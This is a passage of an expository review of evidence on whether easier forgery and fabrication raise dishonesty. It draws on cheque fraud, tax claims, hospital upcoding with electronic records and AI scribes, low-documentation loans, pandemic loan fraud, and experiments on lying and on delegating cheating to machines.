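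Cashiers have a strong reason to check notes, since no central bank compensates people who accept fakes, believing that this would encourage counterfeiting. In 2000 and 2001 a forger in Windsor, Ontario, put tens of thousands of fake $100 notes into circulation, about four for every 10,000 genuine ones. Around 15 per cent of shops between Windsor and Montreal then refused $50 and $100 notes, which protected the shops but inconvenienced people with genuine notes.

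### Cheques in Sweden

In the 1960s, Swedish banks repaid anyone who accepted a false cheque for up to 500 kronor, provided the person paying had shown identification. For cheques under 300 kronor, they paid even if nobody had asked for identification. Thieves stole chequebooks and wrote cheques for just under 300 kronor, and shops accepted them because the bank would cover the loss. The cheques were genuine apart from the signature, so the offence took almost no skill.

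*Macro-measures against Crime* (Knutsson and Kuhlhorn, 1981) shows that reported cheque crimes across Sweden then rose from 10,019 in 1965 to 39,337 in 1970. The police asked for an end to the guarantee and for identity checks on everyone who paid by cheque. Banks and retailers were indifferent at first, and the banks thought an information campaign would be enough. Both groups eventually agreed, and the two changes took effect on 1 July 1971.

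| Year | Cheque crimes, all Sweden | As a percentage of 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 39,337 | 100 |
| 1971 | 23,810 | 61 |
| 1972 | 7,315 | 19 |
| 1973 | 4,926 | 13 |
| 1975 | 7,069 | 18 |
| 1977 | 9,228 | 23 |
| 1978 | 5,667 | 14 |

Cheque crimes are usually said to have fallen by 80 to 90 per cent. That is reasonably accurate for the years after 1971, although the national fall was slightly smaller in 1976 and 1977. A figure of about 60 per cent, also from this case, is easy to misread. Cheque crimes in 1971 were at 61 per cent of their 1970 level, a fall of 39 per cent, and the new rules applied for only six months of that year.

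Punishment had not reduced cheque forgery. Before 1971 the police solved more than half of cases, since one forger often used a whole chequebook and left fingerprints and handwriting, and the courts sentenced most of the active forgers. The offence still nearly quadrupled in five years. As Felson and Clarke would expect, cashiers' requests for an identity card deterred people who had not been deterred by the likelihood of conviction.

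It is clearer that cheque forgery fell than how far it fell. Cheques almost disappeared from Swedish shops in the years just after the change, so forgers had fewer chances to use them, and these figures don't show whether the share of cheques that were false fell as far. Crime reporting may have changed too. Under the guarantee, banks collected the bad cheques and reported each one to the police, but a shop that bore its own loss had less to gain from reporting it.

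Many Swedes had feared that forgers would turn to robbery. To see whether forgers had moved to other crimes, Knutsson and Kuhlhorn first checked burglary and car theft, which fell in 1972 and 1973 and rose again in the next two years. Drug abuse in Stockholm appeared to follow the same pattern, so they did not think they could tell from the totals whether forgers had switched.

They then followed people the Stockholm police had caught for cheque forgery in 1970, and compared them with forgers from 1975 and with people convicted of theft and similar crimes in both years. None of the 1970 forgers had a robbery conviction in the following two years, and the group did not switch systematically to any other offence. After adjusting for age, sex and criminal history, the researchers found that the 1970 forgers with the worst records reoffended less over three years than similar people in the other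 groups.

These are good reasons to doubt large-scale displacement, though the method could have missed a smaller amount. Police files record only the offences that police link to a person. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn also acknowledge that the data would not show whether forgers made up for lost income by stealing more on each occasion.

The forgers also differed from office workers. More than two-thirds of the offenders in the study had previous convictions, and about half of the forgers injected drugs. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn concluded that these offenders committed cheque fraud when it was easy, to supplement their other crimes. If people with such pressing reasons to steal did not replace the lost income, a salaried employee who loses one way of padding expense claims seems even less likely to take up burglary, though the employee might well find another way to pad them.

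### The missing dependants

American taxpayers can reduce their taxable income by claiming dependants, usually their children. Before the 1987 tax year they only had to write each dependant's first name on the form, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could not easily check whether the child existed. From that year they also had to give a Social Security number for every dependant aged five or over.

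In the popular version of the story, seven million dependants disappeared from tax returns, a figure that newspapers explained in two ways. The Los Angeles Times' *The IRS' Case of Missing Children* compared 77 million dependants claimed for 1986 with 70 million for 1987. The Deseret News (1990) reported an IRS study that found 7 million fewer than the agency had projected and put the extra tax at $2.8 billion. It also reported that 11,627 taxpayers had each listed at least seven fewer children than the year before.

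*The Value of Honesty* (LaLumia and Sallee, 2011) gives a lower estimate. People gain and lose dependants every year as children grow up and couples divorce, so the paper uses a panel of tax returns to estimate normal turnover. In a typical year, 14 per cent of taxpayers with dependants lost at least one, compared with 20.3 per cent in 1987. The excess implies that about 2.5 per cent of all taxpayers had cheated, improperly claiming 4.2 million dependants, or 5.5 per cent of the total.

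They tested several innocent explanations. Parents might have had real children without Social Security numbers, but applications for numbers only roughly doubled in 1987, and people who dropped a dependant from their return that year were not unusually likely to add one later. The same tax reform stopped children from claiming an exemption for themselves while their parents also claimed them. That would have reduced parents' claims only where the child was better off claiming alone, and 2 per cent of the children in a 1987 survey sample had an income as high as their parents'. The reform also excused some poor families from filing, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 3.8 million.

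Some of these claims were probably mistakes, not deceptions. Divorced parents may each believe they are entitled to claim the same child, and the Deseret News reported about 1.5 million duplicate claims for 1988. *Erroneous Dependent and Filing Status Claims* (1993), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, estimated that taxpayers still wrongly claimed 9 million dependants for 1988. In most of the cases the auditors analysed, the taxpayer had failed a complicated test of who paid for the dependant's upkeep, and many of those taxpayers lacked the records to pass it. Requiring a number for each child can expose invented children, but it doesn't establish which taxpayer paid for a child's upkeep.

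The GAO also reported that the IRS verified only about 3 per cent of the numbers against other records for 1988. Millions of claims still disappeared. Taxpayers may have assumed that the IRS would check. Some may have been willing to stretch a claim but not to invent an official number, and others may no longer have been able to tell themselves that they were unsure of the rules. The tax data cannot distinguish these reasons, but under any of them a requirement can deter false claims well before anyone enforces it thoroughly.

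LaLumia and Sallee focused on the other 97.5 per cent of taxpayers, who did not lose a dependant in 1987 and so had probably been honest. With almost no effort, each could have saved an average of $275 on their 1986 taxes, about 7 per cent of their bill, by inventing a dependant. About 2 per cent of returns were audited, and the usual penalty was 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, so a cheat who was caught would repay $275 and owe a further $55. Few people cheated, although the expected sanction was only $6.60 and cheating was therefore worthwhile for anyone who valued their honesty at less than about $268.

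Fear of an audit could explain this only if taxpayers greatly overestimated the risk. On these figures, an audit would have had to be more than 83 per cent likely to deter someone with no scruples. In a 1987 survey, 77 per cent of taxpayers said an audit of their own return was not very likely or highly unlikely.

It is harder to rule out that most people never thought of inventing a child, as the Behavioural Insights Team's account of crime would suggest. LaLumia and Sallee respond that the relevant box was near the top of the form and that most taxpayers had claimed a dependant at some point. They add that a person who never looks for ways to cheat is showing a kind of honesty. That is a fair description of character, but such a person might change after a colleague explains how easy cheating is, whereas someone who has already considered it and rejected it will probably reject it again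 next year.

The cheats did not stand to gain more than the honest taxpayers. People who dropped a dependant from their returns in 1987, roughly a third of whom had been cheating, had saved an average of $254 from the last dependant they claimed. Honest taxpayers passed up slightly more, $275, by not cheating. Differences in scruples therefore seem to explain who cheated better than differences in the money at stake. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not tell which individuals had cheated, and the group contained only 721 returns.

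In a footnote, they mention a French reform closer to the problem of false receipts. When France first required taxpayers to send in receipts for their charitable gifts, reported gifts fell by 75 per cent. Some of those donors had presumably given the money and lost the receipts. The rest had been inventing gifts, and they stopped when a false claim required a forged receipt. Such a rule deters much less once anyone can forge a receipt in a minute.

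### Income that someone else reports

In Denmark, as in many countries, employers and banks report most of a person's income directly to the tax authority, so claims about that income do not depend on the taxpayer's documents. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, examined such claims in an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

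Tax evasion was close to zero on income that third parties had reported, but substantial on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Earlier audits and threatening letters had significant effects on how much self-reported income people declared, but none on how much third-party-reported income they declared. A wage earner gains nothing by declaring a lower figure when the employer has already given the tax authority the exact one.

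In an earlier version of the paper, the Danish researchers concluded that evasion is low because people are unable to cheat, not because they are unwilling. LaLumia and Sallee disagree, citing the Americans who could have invented a child and did not. Both findings can be true. Almost nobody cheats when detection is nearly certain, so evidence from such cases cannot show how many people have scruples. Scruples are the main remaining restraint when detection is unlikely, and they were enough to keep the great majority of people honest in the American case.

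The Danish evidence on third-party reporting is also only partly experimental. The study randomly assigned audits and letters, but not whose income third parties reported. Self-employed people have less of their income reported by third parties than employees do, and they may differ in other ways that affect evasion. Still, the near-zero evasion on income reported by third parties is what the theory predicts.

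### Why most of the evidence concerns rising effort

In Sweden, France and the United States, the authorities changed a rule on a known date and officials were already counting the relevant claims, so a rise in the effort of forgery is easy to study. A fall is harder to study because it seldom has a date. Printers improved a little each year and spread from offices to homes, and no agency had planned to measure the result. Institutions also respond while effort is falling, so researchers rarely observe easy forgery with the old checks still in place. In Canada, for example, counterfeiting peaked in the same year that the first striped notes appeared.

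As with the British gas figures, the effect of removing an opportunity may not predict the effect of adding one. In Canada, people seem to have taken years to adopt the new method. AI tools may shorten that delay, since users can describe the document they want instead of learning to edit images. Estimates from the Swedish or American reforms would then be a poor guide to how quickly fabrication would increase, though they are still useful evidence that many fabrications happen only when they are easy.

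In all these cases, individuals deceived a shop, a bank or a tax office. The Swedish banks illustrate how much forgery depends on whether the deceived party minds. They earned enough from cheques to tolerate the forgeries, and because they guaranteed the cheques, shops had no reason to check identity cards. Forgeries declined once the loss fell on the person at the till. An organisation that profits from its own false documents has even less reason to check them than the banks did.

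## Medical billing and loan applications: evidence from organisations' own records

A hospital that overstates how ill its patients are gets paid more, so it has little financial reason to catch the mistake. In the 2000s, many American hospitals replaced paper charts with software that made overstatement easier. Researchers can use these hospitals' bills to test whether organisations misreport more when misreporting takes less work. They can also use loan applications, because some lenders stopped asking applicants to prove what they wrote.

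### How software makes upcoding easier

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, pays hospitals a fixed sum for each stay, and more if the patient has complications. A hospital can therefore earn more by upcoding, which means billing for more serious or complex care than it gave. Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou give an example from 2012 in an early conference paper, *Does the Adoption of EMR Systems Inflate Medicare Reimbursements?* A stay for chronic lung disease earned a hospital $4,865 on average without complications and about $7,900 with a major one, so inventing a major complication would raise the payment by 62 per cent.

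Anyone inventing findings on a paper chart had to write them out. Computerised order entry, the software doctors use to record findings and order drugs, can fill in a chart from a template or copy text from an earlier chart, even another patient's. Carlson School of Management's *Audit helps curb misuse of hospital patient record systems* describes a tuberculosis template that also lists heart disease. If the patient doesn't have heart disease, the doctor has to take the extra step of deleting that line, or the hospital bills for a sicker patient.

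The bill looks the same whether a doctor carelessly overlooks the extra line or managers learn what the template does and keep it because it brings in more money. In the second case, the hospital is deceiving Medicare.

### Two studies of electronic records

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha published the best-known negative result in 2014. According to MDedge's *EHR use hasn’t sent Medicare payments soaring*, they compared 393 hospitals that adopted a basic electronic record system between 2008 and 2010 with 782 similar hospitals that did not. Medicare's payment per discharge grew by $849 at the adopters and by $945 at the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.673). The adopters did not report sicker patients either. Adler-Milstein and Jha suggested that hospitals had already invested heavily in coding before they bought the software. If so, effort was not limiting what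 they billed, since they already paid people to find every billable condition.

By contrast, Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) estimated in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* that hospitals reported a more complex mix of patients after installing computerised order entry, which cost Medicare about $1 billion a year. The increase was smaller where hospitals were subject to the Recovery Audit Program, under which private firms review Medicare claims and keep a percentage of the improper payments they identify.

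The researchers used hospital records from Florida, Arizona, Kentucky and Maryland for 2004 to 2013 and measured the share of patients whom each hospital coded as having a major complication. Auditing began in Florida in 2005, in Arizona in 2007 and in the other two states in 2010, so they could compare hospitals that installed the same kind of software under auditing with hospitals that installed it without auditing. In *Health Insurance and the Role of Health IT Systems*, Ganju (2019) presented effect sizes from a version of the study.

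| Hospitals | Change after installing order entry | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.02 percentage points | No |
| Not subject to audit | +4.2 percentage points | Yes |
| Subject to audit | −0.6 percentage points | No |

In unaudited hospitals, the share did not rise in the years before installation, then jumped by 3 percentage points in the year of installation. That timing makes it less likely that these hospitals had been attracting sicker patients all along.

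For Bauer College of Business' *Reducing Healthcare Costs* (2021), the researchers also filed a public records request to learn which auditing firms could recognise templates and copied text. Firms with that ability reduced the software's effect by about 2.5 points, while the other firms reduced it by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The two estimates' margins of error overlap, so the evidence that this skill matters is only suggestive.

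Some other checks give less support to the 2022 finding about audits. When Ganju allowed each hospital its own trend over time, the estimate for unaudited hospitals fell from 4.2 points to 1.9 and became much less certain. The conference paper, which covered 2,320 hospitals across the country, measured the average complexity of all patients instead of the share with major complications. It found an increase of about 0.3 per cent after installation, and its regression estimated that auditing made no difference to this increase. The 2022 finding therefore depends partly on the choice of hospitals and measure.

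### Why the results differ

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Ganju's slides also show no average effect across all hospitals, and the increase appears only when the unaudited hospitals are analysed separately. But auditing cannot fully explain the difference between the studies, because most of the country had no recovery auditors when the hospitals in Adler-Milstein and Jha's study adopted their systems.

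The kind of software may matter more, because a basic electronic record mainly stores information, while order entry software can also supply it. The conference paper found no rise in reported complexity after hospitals installed a clinical data repository, which only stores patient data.

Adler-Milstein and Jha's comparison was also too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one Ganju and colleagues reported. Medicare received about 10.9 million hospital bills in 2010, so $1 billion a year comes to roughly $91 a bill. On the usual statistical assumptions, the p-value in Adler-Milstein and Jha's comparison implies a margin of error of about $450 either side of the estimate, so their data were compatible with a rise of up to $350 per discharge.

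### Fuller records or false ones

Software can raise bills honestly by reminding busy doctors to record long-standing conditions that they have treated and could bill for. Joiner and Lin (2025), in *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?*, point out that this looks the same as inflated billing in claims data, so they used audit results instead. According to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*, they analysed 3.5 million audits from 2009 to 2015, covering about 70 per cent of US hospitals. Hospitals with computerised order entry had 11.7 per cent fewer underpayments (cases where the hospital had billed too little) than those without it, and no more overpayments.

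This is good evidence that the software helped hospitals claim money they were owed, but weaker evidence that it did not help them claim more than they were owed. Auditors were active nationwide for most of the period, so the study provides little evidence about unaudited hospitals, where Ganju found the increase. An auditor who compares the bill with the chart will also miss a false diagnosis that a template put in the chart. To catch it, the auditor would have to check a source outside the chart, such as a laboratory result, or notice copied text.

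Ganju argues against the innocent explanation because the extra codes disappeared under auditing, which accurate codes should have survived. But auditors earn a fee on the errors they find, and 96 per cent of the errors found in the programme's trial period were overpayments. A hospital facing such an auditor may drop a correct but debatable code to avoid a dispute.

Audits change what hospitals do. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared neighbouring hospitals that came under different auditing firms when Medicare's audit programme expanded in 2011. Auditing an additional 1 per cent of admissions reduced admissions by 2 per cent, and each dollar Medicare spent on monitoring saved it $24 to $29. About 90 per cent of the savings came from admissions that hospitals stopped making, and the rest from money that auditors took back. Shi studied unnecessary hospital stays, not upcoding,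 and she notes that many of these stays may have been honest mistakes that hospitals had no incentive to correct.

### AI note-taking

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor is supposed to review. Other AI tools read the note and suggest billing codes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for either task rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026.

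The most careful study of billing so far found a small increase. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, from January 2023 to April 2025. Medicare prices doctors' work in relative value units. The 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe billed 0.04 more of these units per visit and 1.81 more per week, with the weekly increase worth about $3,000 a year. Part of that increase came from seeing 0.8 more patients a week.

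Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims, but this offers little reassurance because insurers mostly see what the doctor submits, not what happened in the consultation. Doctors also chose whether to use a scribe. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the increase reflects accurate coding or upcoding.

Other reports give larger figures but use weaker methods. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an 11 per cent rise in billed work at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure published by the company that sells the scribe. They also cite a Texas cancer practice where recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. HLTH (2026) describes an analysis by the data company Trilliant Health of six health systems that had adopted scribes. The share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between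 2018 and 2024. Generative AI scribes were not in wide use for most of that period, so they can't account for the whole increase.

Insurers and hospitals both have money at stake in the argument over whether AI has raised billing. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that an association of Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers found a significant rise in maternity cases coded with an acute complication. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls claims that AI has raised billing unsubstantiated and says they ignore that patients are ageing. The two sides may disagree less in private. Advisory Board (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson, who directs a health technology institute, on what investors, insurers and providers tell her: "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity".

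They could all agree on that and still disagree about deception, because a higher bill can come from a more accurate record. For example, a doctor who discussed a patient's diabetes but used to forget to write it down now has it on record and bills more. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the recording of a consultation with the signed note, which would settle the question for each visit. However, GAO reports that some tools do not keep the recording.

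Insurers have acted before it is settled whether easier fabrication leads to more deception. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically reducing many high-level claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. This rule costs honest doctors who write brief notes more than dishonest doctors who write thorough ones.

### Mortgages without proof of income

Before the financial crisis of 2007, American lenders offered low-documentation mortgages, on which borrowers could state an income with little or no proof. The industry called them liar's loans. For *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) obtained records of all 721,767 loans that one large bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70 per cent of the loans were low-documentation, compared with 20 per cent in a national database, so the bank was an extreme case.

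Borrowers on low-documentation loans were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to fall behind than borrowers who had supplied full documents. Credit scores, stated incomes and the other facts the bank had recorded explained almost none of the gap. Jiang and colleagues then estimated what each low-documentation borrower would be expected to earn, and treated the rest of the stated income as a proxy for exaggeration. Real income should help people repay, but borrowers with more of this unexplained income missed more payments, especially on loans that came through independent brokers. On those loans, an increase of one standard deviation in unexplained income raised delinquency by 1.4 percentage points directly, and by 4 points once the researchers included the effect of the larger loans that a higher stated income could secure. The 4-point increase is about half the gap between broker loans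 with full and with low documentation.

The method cannot identify which borrowers lied. Some borrowers really did earn more than people like them, and if their incomes were also unsteady, they could account for part of the pattern. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (2015), which inferred misreporting differently, supports the main finding. It found that suspiciously many borrowers reported assets just above a round number. These borrowers were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind, and over 40 points more likely when nobody had verified their assets.

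Neither study isolates the effect of making fabrication easier. When a bank stops asking for payslips, a borrower no longer has to forge one, but also no longer risks a clerk spotting the forgery. The bank's incentives were also poor. It paid brokers mainly for the number of loans they brought in, and it sold more than 85 per cent of its loans to other investors. It charged only 0.08 to 0.3 percentage points more interest on low-documentation loans and almost nothing extra on loans from brokers. The bank may have been the victim of the false incomes, but it had arranged its business so that it would seldom bear the losses from them.

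### Pandemic business loans

Between April 2020 and May 2021 the US government's Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) supplied $793 billion to small businesses through private lenders, and it forgave most of the loans it later reviewed. Many of the lenders were online firms with few existing customers. In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) looked for four warning signs: a business that appeared in no register, several loans to one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and a job count that differed from the one on an application to another relief programme. Some applicants who listed only themselves on their PPP application had claimed ten employees in the other programme.

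*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (Griffin, 2022) reports 1.41 million questionable loans worth $64.2 billion, out of 11.5 million loans. One cluster consisted of 938 loans of $20,000 each to supposed crop farms in downtown Chicago. The loans were flagged on warning signs, which do not prove fraud. Griffin accepts that some flagged loans were honest, though he thinks the fraudulent loans the measures miss outnumber the honest ones they flag. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* puts the flagged share at 12 per cent overall and 23 per cent among online lenders.

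The ease of applying online does not seem to explain why some online lenders had high rates of suspicious loans. Square and Intuit lent online, and their rates were among the lowest. Both already had many business customers, whose records they could compare with applications, although those customers may also have been more honest to begin with. Applying online was easy from the start, yet Banking Dive reports that online and traditional lenders both began with suspicious rates of about 10 per cent, and that the rate at online lenders then rose to 40 per cent.

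Several things could have driven the increase. Many honest firms may have borrowed early, leaving a larger share of dishonest ones among later applicants. Lenders with high rates of misreporting expanded, and the four largest online lenders earned about $1 billion each in processing fees while the government bore the losses. People also told each other about the scheme. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024) found in *Is Fraud Contagious?* that suspicious loans spread over time between places with strong social ties, and that connected places often used the same lenders. Prosecutors had charged fewer than one in 10,000 of the flagged borrowers by 2022, so those who heard about the scheme had little to deter them.

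Customers of online lenders were more than three times as likely as others to have a felony record, and flagged borrowers were also more likely to have one. So not all of these borrowers were ordinary business owners who gave in to temptation.

### Effort, audit and the organisation's incentives

Of these cases, order entry comes closest to changing only the effort of upcoding, because Medicare's payment rules gave hospitals much the same reason to upcode before and after they installed it. If Ganju's estimates are right, lower effort led to more upcoding only where nobody was likely to check. The Danish tax evidence was similar, with almost no evasion where employers reported income.

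The strength of the audit effect is puzzling, however. Ganju puts the share of claims audited at 10 per cent, and auditors who find upcoding take back only the overpayment. A hospital that invented a complication worth $3,035 would lose that sum at most one time in ten and keep over $2,700 on average, so the risk of repayment should not have stopped a hospital set on cheating. Perhaps the staff time that audits take, or the fear of a fraud case, deterred managers more than the repayment did. Or perhaps much of the upcoding was careless, and the audits gave hospitals a reason to fix neglected templates. If so, the software produced many false records even though very few people decided to lie.

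Incentives can also change billing without any new software. According to the conference paper, after a for-profit chain took over a Miami hospital in 1993, the share of cases coded at the highest rate rose from 31 per cent to 76 per cent within a year and reached 90 per cent by 1995, while a nearby public hospital coded 28 per cent that way. The increase after the takeover is more than ten times the effect that Ganju found for order entry.

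For-profit hospitals also seem to have gained more from the software. In the conference paper, reported complexity rose most at for-profit hospitals after they installed order entry. Joiner and Lin found that underpayments fell by 49.6 per cent at for-profit hospitals, compared with 11.7 per cent on average. An organisation intent on revenue will use an easier tool to claim money it is owed, and may also use it to overclaim where nobody checks.

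## Controlled experiments on cheating and delegation

Hospitals and lenders differed in their incentives and audits as well as in how easily they could overstate, so researchers can't tell from their records alone how much each factor contributed. In experiments, behavioural economists offer people money for a lie that nobody can check, then change one feature of the situation at a time so that they can separate the possible causes.

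### The die-roll task

Many of these experiments use a task that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) introduced in *Lies in Disguise*. Participants roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report, usually with the most for a six. The experimenter cannot tell who lied but can estimate how many did. If 600 honest people roll a die, about 100 should report a six. If 250 report one, about 150 of them lied, which is about 30 per cent of the roughly 500 who rolled something lower.

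Lying in this task takes no effort and carries no risk, so the inequality b > e + p·s + m reduces to b > m, where b is the gain and m is the moral cost. The share of people who lie is therefore a rough estimate of the share whose moral cost is below the payment.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. On average, participants took about a quarter of the extra money they could have earned by lying. If a die pays its number in dollars, honest reports would average $3.50 and universal lying would pay $6, so taking a quarter of the difference gives an average of about $4.10. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, pooled 565 experiments using four tasks and found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that some results were more likely to be published than others.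 The pooled rates are therefore less certain than the number of experiments suggests.

An average of a quarter could mean that a quarter of people lie to the full or that everyone exaggerates slightly. In the original experiment, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that 39 per cent of participants were fully honest and about 20 per cent lied as much as they could, while many others lied part of the way. Partial lying makes sense if bigger lies feel worse, or if people want to look honest and know that the top number is the most suspicious. If lies of every size felt equally bad and looked equally suspicious, anyone willing to lie might as well claim the maximum. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people care both about being honest and about being seen as honest.

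They also found that raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made little difference, although Gerlach and colleagues found that reward size had some effect. If moral costs were spread evenly between $0 and $500, as in the worked example about receipts, the number of people who lied should have risen steadily with the payment. Most people's moral costs may instead be either close to zero or well above $50, in which case easier forgery would tempt few new people to fake a $50 receipt.

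Higher payments may also fail to increase lying because people's reluctance to lie grows with the sum at stake. Someone who feels $4 worth of reluctance about a $5 lie and $40 worth about a $50 lie would lie in the die-roll task at either stake, so the higher payment would appear to have no effect. But the same person would fake a $50 receipt only if forging it took less than $10 worth of effort. The die-roll results therefore can't show that few people would start cheating if forgery became easier, even though they show that many people turn down money they could get by lying.

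Laboratory results may also exaggerate how much people lie elsewhere. Abeler, Becker and Falk phoned a representative sample of Germans at home and gave them a strong financial reason to misreport, with no chance of detection. The answers were close to what honest people would have reported. This may be partly because participants would have had to lie aloud to another person, unlike someone typing into an expenses system.

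### Lying by leaving an answer alone

Several experiments vary how much a person has to do to lie. *Want honesty?* (2015), a summary from the University of Toronto, describes one by Nina Mazar and Scott Hawkins in which a false answer paid more than the true one. Participants cheated most when the computer had entered the false answer and they only had to leave it. They cheated less when they had to enter it themselves, and hardly at all when they had to replace a true answer the computer had entered.

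Effort cannot explain much of this, since typing over an answer takes about as long as filling in a blank one. Mazar and Hawkins suggest that overriding a true answer is psychologically harder because it means rejecting a true statement as well as making a false one. The hospital template for tuberculosis, by contrast, already has a false answer filled in.

Rimma Teper and Michael Inzlicht found a similar pattern with a maths test in a 2011 study. Participants heard that the software had a fault. According to the University of Toronto's *Why do people behave badly?* (2010), one group would see the answer to a question if they pressed the space bar, and the other would see it unless they pressed the enter key within five seconds. The second group cheated much more. Teper thinks that guilt and shame are weaker when a person does wrong by doing nothing. But slow or distracted people in the second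 group would also have seen answers without meaning to, so carelessness may explain some of the difference.

*Legitimate lies* reports four online experiments with a heads-or-tails game that could wrongly tell players they had won. Players were more likely to keep quiet when wrongly told they had won than to claim a win when correctly told they had lost. The last two experiments suggested that this was because people felt more entitled to withhold the truth when the mistake was someone else's. An employee whose AI tool drafts an inflated expense report could feel the same way.

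Omission may also lower the punishment a person can expect, as well as making the act feel less wrong. *The Omission Strategy* describes a game in which one player could take another's money either by acting or by failing to act, and a third player could sometimes punish the taker. When punishment was possible, takers more often took the money by failing to act.

Many older findings come from small samples and should be read with care. In one well-known experiment with 72 participants, time pressure increased cheating. *Does Honesty Require Time?* repeated it with 428 people and found no effect. The finding about omission has better support, since several groups have obtained it with different tasks, but it does not always appear. Fosgaard (2019), in *Defaults and dishonesty*, put default answers into a die-roll task. High defaults led members of the general public to report higher numbers,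 but had no such effect on students. Low defaults did not make the public report lower numbers.

### Tax forms with the answers filled in

Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, tested defaults on 554 working adults in the UK. Each participant filled in a tax return using the accounts of an imaginary taxpayer and kept whatever income was left after tax and fines. They could gain up to £13.56 by cheating and faced at most a 10 per cent chance of an audit. Some forms already listed the income from self-employment, either correctly or with one of its two sources missing.

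The true income, after the expenses that the researchers could verify, was 69,800 units of the experiment's currency.

| How the form arrived | Average declared | Share of true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 58,629 | 84% |
| Correct figure entered | 61,936 | 89% |
| Figure too low | 49,456 | 71% |
| Figure too low, and a box to tick before changing it | 44,547 | 64% |
| Figure too low, with a warning always on screen | 52,190 | 75% |
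| Figure too low, with a warning only after a low entry | 55,660 | 80% |

The tick box, the closest thing here to a test of effort, made people less honest. It also reduced the share of fully honest participants, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). However, the tick box changed the effort of telling the truth, whereas a receipt generator changes the effort of lying. The warning said that most people in the taxpayer's position entered more than 40,000 and that lower figures were more likely to bring an audit. The warning worked better when it responded to what the person had just typed.

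Inertia explains only part of the under-reporting. Of the 43 people who declared too little on the plain form with the low figure, 15 left the error in place and were otherwise accurate. The others cheated more actively, for instance by also inflating an expense. Fonseca and Grimshaw suggest that the error showed participants what the tax office did not know, which would have made detection seem less likely.

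Similar experiments have produced conflicting results on prefilled tax forms that understate income. Fochmann, Müller and Overesch (2018), in *Less cheating?*, found that people were as honest on these forms as on blank ones. NIAS's *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* describes an experiment by Wilco van Dijk and colleagues in which participants were least honest on the understated forms. In both experiments, correct entries increased honesty. Fochmann, Hechtner and colleagues (2021), in *Combating overreporting of deductions in tax returns*, found that prefilling deductions also reduced evasion, but abolishing some deductions did not, because participants shifted their cheating to the remaining ones.

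### Telling a machine to cheat

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments in four main studies. In the first study, 597 Americans did a die-roll task with ten rolls, earning one cent for each point reported. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, so the researchers knew the true results. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest participants earned 35 cents and lying could add at most another 25.

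Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to leave the reporting to a machine. The researchers varied how people instructed it.

| Who reported the rolls | What a full cheat did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported ten sixes | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Told it to report a six whatever the roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose example data in which every report was a six | About 50% |
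| A machine pursuing a goal | Turned a dial to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of those offered a machine used it, regardless of its type, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Confused participants choosing at random could have produced an honesty rate of 14 per cent on the dial. It had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted a participant as honest only at the end marked for accuracy. But random choices would have put only one person in seven at the opposite end, and at least a quarter of participants chose it. Many people evidently wanted the machine to inflate their earnings. The results also held up when the researchers changed the labels on the dial.

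Köbis and colleagues expected people to cheat more when they could leave the method vague, but were surprised that cheating rose even when participants spelled out the false reports rule by rule. One reason may be that participants write the rules before they have a particular die roll to misreport. These first two studies used simple programs instead of generative AI. Neither included a human assistant for comparison, so they can't show whether people cheat more through a machine than through another person.

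### Human and machine accomplices

The third study made that comparison by having 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for a chatbot and for a human agent. About a quarter said they had intended to ask for some cheating, which is close to the rate for explicit rules. The difference between what they asked of the chatbot and of the human could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

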